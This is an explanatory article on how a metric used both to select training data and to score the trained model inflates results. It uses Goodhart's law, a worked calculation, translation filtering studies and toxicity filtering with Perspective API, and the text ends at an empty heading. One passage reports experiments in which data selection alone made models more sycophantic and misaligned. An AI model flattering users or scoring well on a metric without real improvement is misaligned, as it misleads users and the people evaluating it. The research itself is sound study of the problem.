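# Using the Same Metric to Filter Training Data and to Evaluate the Trained Model

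## How a score that selects training data can inflate its own results

Developers who have more training examples for a language model than they can use, or who suspect that many are poor, rarely have the money to pay people to read them all. Instead, they use an automatic metric, which is any procedure that gives a text a score. Some metrics are formulas that count the words a text shares with a reference answer. Others are trained models. A common kind today is the judge, a language model prompted to score one text or compare two. Developers also use these metrics to evaluate the trained model. When they use the same metric to select the data and to evaluate the model, the final score can rise by more than the model has improved.

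Take a company that wants a small model to answer customers' emails. Its staff have written 100,000 replies over the years, some careful and some careless. The company proceeds in four steps:

1. A judge scores each of the 100,000 replies.
2. The company keeps the 10,000 replies with the highest scores and discards the rest. This step is filtering.
3. The company trains its model on those 10,000.
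4. The model answers a batch of new emails, the same judge scores the answers, and the company reports the average beside that of a model trained on 10,000 replies drawn at random.

Suppose the judge gives somewhat higher marks to replies that open with an apology and lay out their advice in bullet points, whether or not the advice is right. A metric preference is a feature like these, which the metric consistently rewards even though it does not improve the output. Replies with sound advice also score higher, so the 10,000 that pass the filter are better than average but also contain more apologies and bullet points. The model learns both the sound advice and the style, and both raise the marks for its answers to new emails. The company sees only a single score, which does not separate the two. Inflation is the part of the measured gain that does not correspond to better replies. In *LLM-Evaluation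 Tropes*, a catalogue of ways that automatic judging can mislead research on search systems, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) use the term circularity for the general problem, in which the evaluation signal has leaked into the system being evaluated.

The company cannot tell how much of its gain is real, even though nobody cheated and the filter may well have been worth using.

### Goodhart's law

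The underlying idea goes back to at least 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In the later, looser version that most people know, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the adage. They start with a decision maker who cares about a goal, G, but can measure only a proxy, M. The decision maker admits only the cases with M ≥ c, where c is a chosen threshold. In step 2 of the email pipeline, the cases are candidate replies, M is the judge's score, and G is the worth of a reply to the customer who receives it.

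The simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. A reply can clear the threshold because it is good, because the error raised its score, or both. The replies that pass therefore have above-average quality and above-average error, so their scores overstate their quality on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest recruits will on average play less well than their height suggests. The paper describes this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because someone who knows the size of the error can use Bayesian reasoning to discount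 the score accordingly.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. The proxy tracked the goal in the ordinary cases where someone checked, but selection pushes into a region where that relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may rest on a simplified model that fits the middle range well but is wrong at the extremes, or the relation itself may change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond its design limits. For the email company, the judge's scores might track quality well among ordinary replies, while the highest scores go mostly to replies crammed with every feature the judge rewards. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

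Causal and adversarial Goodhart require more than selection. In the causal variant, the decision maker intervenes on something that affects the proxy and weakens the proxy's link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes their scores on two tests less correlated. Step 3 of the pipeline is partly causal in this sense, since training can teach a model to write bullet points without improving its advice. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims who games the proxy, but a filter can inflate its results without such an agent.

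### Metrics that score what they have influenced

Goodhart's law covers proxies of every kind. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the narrower problem a name, metric interference, and a notation. They work on machine translation, but the notation fits any task. An ordinary evaluation has the form

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the input, h(x) the model's output, r a reference answer, and q̂ the metric's estimate of quality. (Some metrics do without r, and others without x.) Interference occurs when a metric has influenced the output that comes up for scoring:

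q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The output now depends on M′ as well as on the input. M′ may be M itself or a different metric whose scores correlate with M's for reasons unrelated to quality. Pombal and colleagues call M′ the interfering metric. "Selecting metric" is a plainer name, since in all the cases here M′ is used to choose data, outputs or rewards.

Influence can be direct or indirect. It is direct when the metric picks among finished outputs: a translation system writes 20 versions of a sentence, say, and releases the one that the metric selects. It is indirect when the metric changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model will write. With θ standing for the weights, the notation becomes

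q̂ = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

Filtering has this form because the choice of training examples shapes the weights. Preference optimisation, which tunes a model towards outputs that score higher on the metric, has the same form.

Under direct influence, the same metric scores each reported output twice, first to select it and then to evaluate it. Any error that raised a translation's score above those of the other 19 candidates is still present in the evaluation. After filtering, the metric evaluates outputs it has never scored before, so its earlier use can affect them only through what the model learned. Pombal and colleagues expected direct influence to distort evaluation more, and it did in their comparison.

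The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues point out that researchers who do this assume, often without saying so, that the two metrics share nothing beyond their agreement with human judgement. They doubt this assumption holds in translation, where most metrics have similar training data and architectures.

### The difference from test-set contamination

Test-set contamination, a better-known problem, also inflates scores. It occurs when test questions leak into the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores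 rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the uncontaminated level, near zero, because the models had memorised particular solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply to other problems.

Rewording test tasks does not always expose a leak. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing to indicate which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and the advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after the tasks were paraphrased. On tasks whose answers a model had not seen, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

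A developer who suspects contamination can therefore write new questions, but these don't correct for a metric preference. The model still puts apologies and bullet points in every email, and the judge still raises the score for them.

Some definitions of contamination are broad enough to make it hard to distinguish from circularity. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts exact copies of test items and items with the same meaning, but also "domain-level" contamination, in which the training examples only come from the same distribution as the test, like two random halves of one benchmark. This resembles filtering because test items need not appear in the training data. But the benchmark's answer key is still correct, so a model that has learned the domain scores well by giving right answers, whereas under circularity the scoring itself is inaccurate.

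Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found another sign that the two problems work differently. They studied judges that grade models trained on text written by the judge or a related model, and they describe what leaks as style, format and wording. Within the model families they tested, scores for the smallest models were the most biased. Contamination usually affects larger models more, because they memorise more. The researchers conjecture that a small model may learn only the surface features that recur throughout its data.

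### A worked calculation

Inflation can be large even when the judge is decent and nothing strange happens at the extremes. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented round numbers; it describes no real system. Suppose a reply's score is the sum of three parts:

score = Q + B + noise

Q is the quality of the reply. B is the marks the judge adds for features it prefers, here apologies and bullet points. The noise is error specific to one reply, such as the judge misreading an order number, with no pattern a model could learn. All three are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0. Their variances, which measure how widely each part spreads, are 1 for Q, 0.5 for B and 0.5 for the noise. A model trained on a random sample of replies would therefore average 0, and each figure below is a gain over that baseline.

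This would be a respectable judge. Over the whole pool its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the score has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. The company keeps the top 10% of replies. On a normal curve, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and averages 1.755 above it. The 1.755 figure appears in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a Dutch reference table for animal breeders, who use the same calculation when selecting a tenth of a population to breed from. The selected replies therefore have an average judge score of 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48.

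When a sum of independent normal parts is high, each part accounts on average for a share of the excess equal to its share of the variance. Quality supplies 1 of the 2 units of variance, so it accounts for half of the excess of 2.48, or 1.24. Preference and noise each supply a quarter of the variance, so each accounts for 0.62.

The company then trains its model. We assume that the model's answers to new emails reproduce the average quality and preference of the replies it learned from. The model cannot reproduce the noise, because the noise had no pattern. Its new answers average 1.24 + 0.62 = 1.86 on the judge, but their true quality averages 1.24.

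| Part of the score | Variance in the pool | Average in the selected replies | Average in the model's new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (Q) | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Metric preference (B) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Total on the judge | 2 | 2.48 | 1.86 |

A company that reported the judge's average for the selected replies would claim 2.48 for a quality of 1.24. Testing on new emails removed half of that 1.24 excess, the 0.62 that was luck, but left the 0.62 that the model learned. This suggests that direct influence is worse because, when a metric picks finished outputs, the reported figure includes the luck too.

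Of the 1.86 that the company reports, 0.62, or one third, is inflation. That fraction is the variance of the preference B divided by the sum of the variances of B and quality Q, here 0.5 ÷ 1.5, so a stricter filter does not change it. If the company keeps the best half of the pool, the judge gives a score of 0.85 for a quality of 0.56; if it keeps the best 1%, the judge gives a score of 2.83 for a quality of 1.88. The overstatement grows from 0.28 to 0.94, but the real gain grows in proportion.

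A company that knew those variances could simply cut its figure by a third, which is the discount that *Embedded Agency* describes. In practice, the company sees only the total. To split it into quality and preference, the company would need a measure of quality unaffected by the preference, and it could have used that measure for the evaluation instead.

Suppose the company instead uses a second judge that had no part in the filtering (a held-out judge). Its preferences are as strong as the first judge's, with a variance of 0.5, and the two sets of preferences have a correlation of 0.6. For example, both judges might give extra marks for bullet points, but only the first for apologies. The second judge's preferences then add 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37 to the average, so the average score from the second judge is 1.24 + 0.37 = 1.61. Inflation has fallen by only 40%, from 0.62 to 0.37. When the preferences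 are equally strong, the share of inflation that a held-out judge removes is one minus the correlation, which nobody knows in advance. Because both judges show a large gain, the company could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation of the first judge's result.

Comparisons between filters are even less reliable. Suppose a rival filter has the same noise but a much weaker preference, with variance 0.1 and unrelated to the first judge's. Its score has variance 1.6, and its top tenth has an average quality of 1.39, better than the original filter's 1.24. But the first judge will rate the rival's model at 1.39 and the original model at 1.86, so a company that relies on those ratings will pick the worse model. Pombal and colleagues found this problem in real translation filters, where most metrics agreed that filtering helped but each favoured the model trained on data it had selected.

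### Which assumptions matter

The result depends most on the assumption that the model picks up the preference as fully as the quality. There is good evidence that a model can pick up a preference from selection alone. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers started with 740,000 existing pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. They scored every pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic strengthened a small model's preference for the marked response, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores. They wrote no new responses, but cut the existing ones to 20 tokens (word fragments). All five models trained on the selected pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection, and a similar filter for misaligned behaviour also worked. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique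 in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, where they stress that a model does not always learn what its dataset was meant to teach. A filter designed to transmit a trait has a stronger effect than one whose preference is a by-product, so these experiments show that selection can transmit a preference, but not how strongly an ordinary judge would transmit its own.

Models may learn the judge's preferences more readily than quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its fluent, confident, well-structured style but remained weak on factual accuracy. If the email model reproduced all of the preference but only half of the quality, the measured gain would be 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24, half of it inflation. If it reproduced all of the quality but only half of the preference, the gain would be 1.55, one fifth of it inflation.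 A third is therefore only a rough midpoint.

Independence between quality and error is another simplification. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They write the proxy as goal plus discrepancy, with a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the discrepancy and c for the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. If both are normal, the goal's share of a very high score is

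(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

In the email example, a is 1, b is 1 (preference and noise together), and c is 0, so the formula gives one half, matching the calculation above.

Inflation depends on the sign of the covariance between Q and B. Suppose the staff who know the products best also like bullet points, so that the covariance is 0.25. The same steps then put inflation at three eighths of the measured gain. If the experts tend to write plain paragraphs and the covariance is −0.25, inflation falls to a quarter. At −0.5 it disappears, because the high-scoring replies contain no more of the rewarded features than the average reply does. But the quality of the selected replies then averages only 0.88, because the judge marks down the experts' style.

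The normal curve also keeps the outcome mild. Within the selected tenth, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.71 to 0.38, and it would approach zero as the threshold became stricter. Quality still rises with the threshold, so selecting on the score continues to help, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

Errors are more dangerous when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than on a normal curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines whether Goodhart's law takes a weak form, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, or a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. As the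 threshold m rises, the expected value of the goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now stands for the shape of the error's tail. With b = 3, doubling an already high threshold divides the expected goal by about four. A lighter tail (a larger b) makes the fall steeper in their example. Heavier tails were worse in earlier work that assumed the error was independent of the goal, which suggests that how the error relates to the goal can matter as much as how extreme it gets.

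For the email company, a heavy tail could consist of 300 garbled replies that the judge gives full marks because of some quirk. Among the 10,000 selected replies, they make up 3% and do little damage. If the company tightens the filter and keeps only the 300 highest-scoring replies, they could be the entire training set. The fraction would then no longer stay fixed at one third, and quality would no longer rise steadily.

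Inflation would be zero if the judge's errors were all noise, because the variance of B would then be 0 and fresh answers would score exactly their quality. It would also be zero if the model did not learn the judge's preference in training. An independent evaluator, one that does not share the selecting metric's errors, would give a score of 1.24 even to a model that had learned every preference in the data. Careful human rating can serve this purpose, as can running the code for programming tasks. Inflation also cancels when the company compares two models that learned the preference equally well, as two models trained on the same filtered replies might.

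All of this assumes that someone can tell which features belong to Q and which to B. If customers find bulleted replies easier to follow, some of the marks for bullet points reflect real quality, and the true inflation is smaller than one third. Deciding which features belong to which requires evidence from outside the judge, such as what customers do with the replies.

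## Translation models trained on data chosen by a quality metric

Machine translation is a good field for studying inflation in real systems because it has many competing metrics and years of human ratings to test them on. The older metrics compare a machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that the two share, and chrF does much the same with characters. Neural metrics are language models trained on human ratings, so they can give a high score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

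Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference translation. A QE metric takes only the source sentence and the translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. This suits filtering, because a training corpus pairs each sentence with a translation but has no separate reference to compare it with.

### From removing noise to selecting quality

Translation corpora taken from the web contain a lot of rubbish, and for years filters were meant to remove it. A typical filter estimated whether the two sentences in a pair were translations of each other at all. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, asked whether a QE metric could pick the better translations from a corpus that was already fairly clean. Bernier-Colborne and Lo had already used a QE metric as one component of a filter in 2019, but later work usually cites the 2023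 paper for the practice.

One study took 293 million English–German sentence pairs, 55 million English–Chinese and 34 million English–Japanese, kept the half that scored best on a quality estimation (QE) metric, and trained new models on it. The study tried two QE metrics, COMETKiwi and its own reference-free version of BLEURT, called BLEURTQE.

The researchers saw the risk of circularity. One of their filters was derived from BLEURT, and they had also used BLEURT to decide which saved version of each model to keep, so they based their main results on another neural metric, COMET-22, "to avoid overfitting". They reported BLEURT, BLEU and chrF scores in an appendix. However, COMET-22 is closely related to COMETKiwi, their other filter, so it was a better safeguard for the BLEURT-based filter than for COMETKiwi.

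On the English-to-Chinese test from WMT23, the 2023 round of the field's main annual competition, filtering with COMETKiwi raised COMET-22 from 79.7 to 82.5 and BLEU from 43.4 to 44.0, compared with training on all the data. On a set of talks from computational linguistics conferences, filtering barely changed COMET-22 (84.2 to 84.1), which the paper counts as keeping performance, but lowered BLEU from 52.5 to 47.9. Training on a random half of the data gave a COMET-22 score of 82.1 and a BLEU of 47.6. Compared with random selection, the filter therefore avoided nearly all of the loss in COMET-22 but almost none of the loss in BLEU. BLEU is the cruder metric and may have missed valid rewordings, but COMET-22 may also have scored the filtered model too highly because it is related to COMETKiwi, the metric that chose the data.

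QE metrics can make many errors. Peter and colleagues measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.51 between their two metrics and expert ratings of individual translations, compared with the 0.71 correlation between the invented judge's scores and quality in the email example. Some of that shortfall comes from noise in the ratings, and some of the metrics' error is noise that a model can't learn. But some of the metrics' error is consistent. When the researchers read the discarded German–English pairs, they found that BLEURTQE had removed many sentences from the Bible, probably because the language was archaic. They also planted faulty pairs in the corpus and set the threshold so that half of all pairs passed. Of the pairs in which one side was a copy of the other, 48% or 64% passed, depending on which side was the copy. An older noise filter removed all of these copied pairs.

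Nobody rated the output of the trained models. The human inspection covered only the training data.

### Three filters with three different winners

Pombal and colleagues tested whether the qualities a filter selects for carry over to the trained model and affect its scores. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million in OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. One version of the model was trained on random pairs. The other three were each trained on the pairs that scored highest on a different neural QE metric: COMETKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX.

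Each filter kept only 0.8% of the pool, whereas Peter and colleagues kept half. Different metrics are more likely to choose different pairs from a large pool, and here their selections were almost entirely different. The overlaps that Pombal and colleagues report work out to about 6% of pairs for COMETKiwi and MetricX, and about 0.04%, or some 30 pairs, for XCOMET and MetricX. Two random samples of that size would share about 640 pairs. An overlap below chance suggests that XCOMET and MetricX give their very highest scores to different kinds of sentence. Under extremal Goodhart, we would expect problems at such extreme scores.

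These are some of the scores on the English-to-Chinese part of WMT23. A score is in bold if the same metric was used to select the model's training data. The XCOMET and MetricX scores are from the reference-free versions, which were also used for the filtering.

| Training pairs chosen by | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 59.71 | 21.70 |
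| COMETKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | 62.73 | 26.16 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 59.05 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 61.87 | 23.07 |

Each of the three metrics gives the highest score to the model trained on data it selected. At most one of the three filters can have produced the best model, so at least two of the metrics rank the wrong model first.

A developer choosing between the COMETKiwi and XCOMET filters would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two metrics they used for evaluation. The COMETKiwi-filtered model is ahead by 4.45 points on COMETKiwi but behind by 1.52 on XCOMET, and the scales differ, so one gap can't be subtracted from the other. The COMETKiwi-filtered model also does better on BLEU, chrF, BLEURT, COMET-22 and both versions of MetricX. The XCOMET-filtered model does better on only one other metric, the version of XCOMET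 that uses a reference. Supplying a reference did not remove the advantage of filtering with XCOMET, presumably because the two versions have similar architectures and training data.

There is also strong evidence that the gain is real. Pombal and colleagues scored the models on nine metrics, and the filtered models beat the model trained on randomly chosen data in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two showed small drops, with XCOMET filtering lowering BLEURT from 59.71 to 59.05 and MetricX filtering lowering chrF from 24.36 to 24.04. COMETKiwi filtering added almost 4.5 points of BLEU. BLEU only counts matching words and is not trained on human ratings, so it is unlikely to share many of COMETKiwi's biases. Across translations of the same sentences, COMETKiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with BLEU's, compared with 0.62 with those of reference-free MetricX.

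Beating a random sample of web data is fairly easy, though. Some of those 80,000 random pairs will have been misaligned or garbled, and a filter could do better just by avoiding them. The agreement among metrics is good evidence that filtering helps, but it is little help in choosing among three good filters.

### The other language directions

Pombal and colleagues ran the same experiment from English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, and they write that similar conclusions hold. The results in their appendix support this for the value of COMETKiwi filtering, which improved every score in every direction, but not for self-preference. The COMETKiwi-filtered model has the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including all of those on XCOMET. The exception is the reference-based MetricX for English to German, on which the MetricX-filtered model scores 3.99 against 4.11 (lower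 is better). From German to English, filtering with MetricX worsened the model's score on MetricX, from 5.94 to 7.34.

So the neat pattern in the table is a result from one direction out of four. It would be a mistake to conclude that inflation was absent from the others, because a metric can overrate its own model and still rank it second when a rival is much better. English to German has a clear example. Compared with random data, XCOMET filtering had these effects:

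- chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61, and BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17.
- COMETKiwi fell from 65.76 to 59.18.
- The error score on reference-free MetricX rose from 6.65 to 10.06.
- XCOMET itself rose from 61.23 to 63.00.

A developer who filtered and evaluated with XCOMET alone would have reported a modest improvement in a model that had probably become much worse. Checking with BLEURT would not have revealed the problem, because BLEURT also rose slightly, from 53.61 to 53.97.

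The tables give one score per model and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but an 11-point drop in chrF is unlikely to be.

The more serious limitation is that no people rated these models' translations. The human ratings Pombal and colleagues did have were for translations that a metric had picked at test time. The experiment can therefore show that metrics disagree, sometimes in the way circularity predicts, but not how much of the 4.45-point lead is inflation or which filter produced the best translation model. Pombal and colleagues call for more datasets that combine metric interference with human judgements.

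### A larger comparison in African languages

In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more data and newer models. They machine-translated English text into 19 African languages, producing over 135 million sentence pairs. For each of three metrics, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the 2 million pairs per language that scored highest. The metrics were MetricX and two that specialise in African languages, AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET.

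The MetricX filter improved the MetricX score by 13.3% over random selection, but lowered chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, by 0.16%. The SSA-COMET filter improved MetricX by only 5.84%, but had the best results on chrF++ (up 1.22%) and SSA-COMET (up 4.85%). The metrics use different scales, so the sizes of these percentages can't be compared across metrics, but the ranking of the filters again depends on the metric. Someone who looked only at MetricX would pick the MetricX filter, the only one that did slightly worse than random selection on chrF++.

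Circular evaluation can also influence later decisions. Gritta and colleagues tested whether it matters which side of a pair the QE metric treats as the source. Scoring pairs in the opposite direction to training made the model 12% worse on MetricX and 3.1% worse on SSA-COMET, and they concluded that filters should score pairs in the training direction. On chrF++, however, scoring in the opposite direction made the model 0.1% better. COMET-22, which was not used for filtering, showed a 1.5% loss, so the advice may well be right, but most of the apparent penalty comes from metrics that were used to select the data.

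For their final models, they averaged the three selection metrics into one score, calibrated so that zero corresponds to a typical human translation, and kept machine translations that scored at least 0.68. They note that the resulting data scores higher than their human translations. This is expected, because the threshold keeps only pairs that score above a typical human translation.

To check for circularity, Gritta and colleagues ranked all the systems in their study on each metric. The rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958 between chrF++ and SSA-COMET, and they concluded that their gains were very unlikely to be an artefact of the filter. This result is reassuring about the large gaps between their models and weaker ones. It is less informative about inflation, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, and a model's score can be inflated without changing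 its rank. The same metrics disagreed when the models differed only in their filters.

They also used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to compare their 2-billion-parameter model with two rivals, and the ranking was the same. The researchers list the lack of human ratings as a limitation, and add that the QE metrics had been trained on only some of the languages they were used to filter.

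### What human raters found

Human raters have evaluated some translation models trained on data that a metric selected. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and its severity. The errors add up to a penalty, so lower scores are better.

In the earlier study, *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023), Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues had a model write 256 German translations of each English sentence, kept the one that scored best on a QE version of MetricX, and trained on the results. The metric was used to choose among newly generated translations rather than existing pairs, but it still influenced the trained model only through the data. The researchers warned that the selecting metrics "cannot be trusted as unbiased measures of model quality", and hired nine professional translators to evaluate the translations.

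The starting model had already learned from human translations and had an MQM score of 1.183. Further training on its own selected translations lowered the score to 1.099, or 7% fewer penalty points, and training on selected translations from a larger model, PaLM-2, lowered it to 1.085. The 1.099 is better evidence for the effect of selection, which is the most likely cause of the improvement when a model learns from its own output rather than a stronger model's. The raters did not score a control model trained on unselected translations. On Comet20, a metric not used in the selection, the control scored 60.06, below the starting model's 60.95, while the model trained on selected translations scored 61.11. The increase from 60.95 was not statistically significant, but the control's lower score makes it hard to attribute the improvement to extra training alone.

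*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a newer and much broader test. For each source sentence, the team generated 128 translations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used MetricX to select the best. The team had also used MetricX to help choose the source sentences, and after training the models on the selected translations, it used MetricX as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning. It then evaluated the models on MetricX. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average error score fell 23.5%, from 4.04 to 3.09, and scores improved in all 55 language pairs.

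Professional translators rated translations in ten language pairs. They found the new model better than the original Gemma 3 in seven pairs, about the same in the two pairs that translate into German, and worse from Japanese to English. In that last pair, the penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names. The simple average of the penalties across all ten pairs fell from 6.43 to 5.85, or 9%.

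For two of these pairs, the main text of the report also gives MetricX scores, which can be compared with the human ratings. From English to Swahili, the two agree fairly well, with the MetricX error score falling by 25% and the human penalty by 19%. From English to German, the MetricX score fell by 27%, from 1.63 to 1.19, but the human penalty rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The human raters worked on a different test set, so this difference is not a clean measure of inflation in the MetricX scores. It also can't be attributed to the filter, because the reinforcement learning and the help from Gemini could also have contributed.

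Both studies support the view that selecting data with a metric can produce translations that professionals prefer. Neither asked raters to compare two models that differed only in the metric used to select their data. That comparison is needed to settle a disagreement like the one between COMETKiwi and XCOMET, and it would not require a large study. Translators could rate the four English-to-Chinese models on a few hundred sentences without knowing which filter selected each model's data.

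## Toxicity filtering and testing with the same classifier

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021), an early study of this problem in AI safety, used one classifier both to remove toxic text from a model's training data and to measure the toxicity of the model's output. People also rated the output, so the study compares the classifier's scores with human judgement on the same models. That comparison is still useful, although the models are tiny by current standards and the classifier will shut down at the end of 2026.

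### Perspective API and RealToxicityPrompts

The classifier was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained it on labelled online comments and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

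Publishers used Perspective to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It also became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers filtered training data with it in 29 of those papers and evaluated language models with it in 61.

Many of those evaluations used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It consists of 100,000 snippets of English web text, each with a toxic or non-toxic label from Perspective. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each snippet, 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. The benchmark has two measures:

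- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

### Filtering with the classifier that sets the test

Welbl and colleagues trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each on C4, a public corpus of English web pages. They trained one on the whole corpus and the other three on versions without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively on Perspective.

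The researchers explain in a footnote that another classifier could have done the filtering, and that they chose Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". They were more careful with a second method, which filtered finished outputs instead of training data. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier based on BERT, an older language model, accepted the first one it scored below 0.01. The researchers used this classifier specifically to avoid both filtering and evaluating with Perspective. They therefore kept Perspective from selecting outputs directly, but still let it influence them through the training data. The BERT classifier was not fully independent of Perspective either, since it was trained on CivilComments, a collection of labelled comments published by Jigsaw's researchers.

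The filters were also strict. Welbl and colleagues consider 0.7 to 0.9 a sensible threshold for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, partly because the makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities and slurs. The strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, so more than 99% of what it removed scored below 0.5. At such low scores, a slight bias against a word or a dialect can exclude a harmless page.

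This table gives the probability of toxicity for the four models.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

On toxic prompts, the strictest filter cut the measure by more than half. Rejecting outputs with the BERT classifier, without filtering the training data, cut it more, from 0.87 to 0.31. Using both methods lowered it to 0.08.

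### Human ratings of the same models

The researchers prepared 300 continuations from each model or combination of methods, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long because 20 tokens were often too few to judge. Text with high toxicity scores had become rare, so the researchers included more of it and then weighted the ratings to correct for this. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

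Average human-rated toxicity also fell, and the methods that did better on Perspective generally did better with the raters, so at least part of the improvement was real.

Among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. One model that was trained with the strictest filter and also used output rejection wrote a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95.

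Agreement between raters and classifiers also changed. The figures below are rank correlations between human ratings and the scores of each classifier.

| Model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output rejection only | 0.35 | 0.62 |
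| Training filter at 0.05 and output rejection | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Filtering the training data at 0.05 reduced Perspective's agreement with people much more than the BERT classifier's. Circularity would produce this pattern, because selecting on a metric makes it less informative. But in output rejection, the BERT classifier selected the outputs and Perspective still lost agreement, so selection by the same metric can't fully explain the drops. A third method, PPLM, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, raised Perspective's agreement to 0.59.

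The correlation fell most at the top of the scale. For continuations of toxic prompts with scores above 0.75, it fell from 0.65 in the unfiltered model to 0.13 in the most strictly filtered one. In the lowest quarter of the scale, it rose from 0.32 to 0.59. For non-toxic prompts, the correlation in the top band fell from −0.11 to −0.33. These figures are rough because the researchers drew only 15% of the rated texts from the top band.

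### Why the remaining toxicity looked worse than it was

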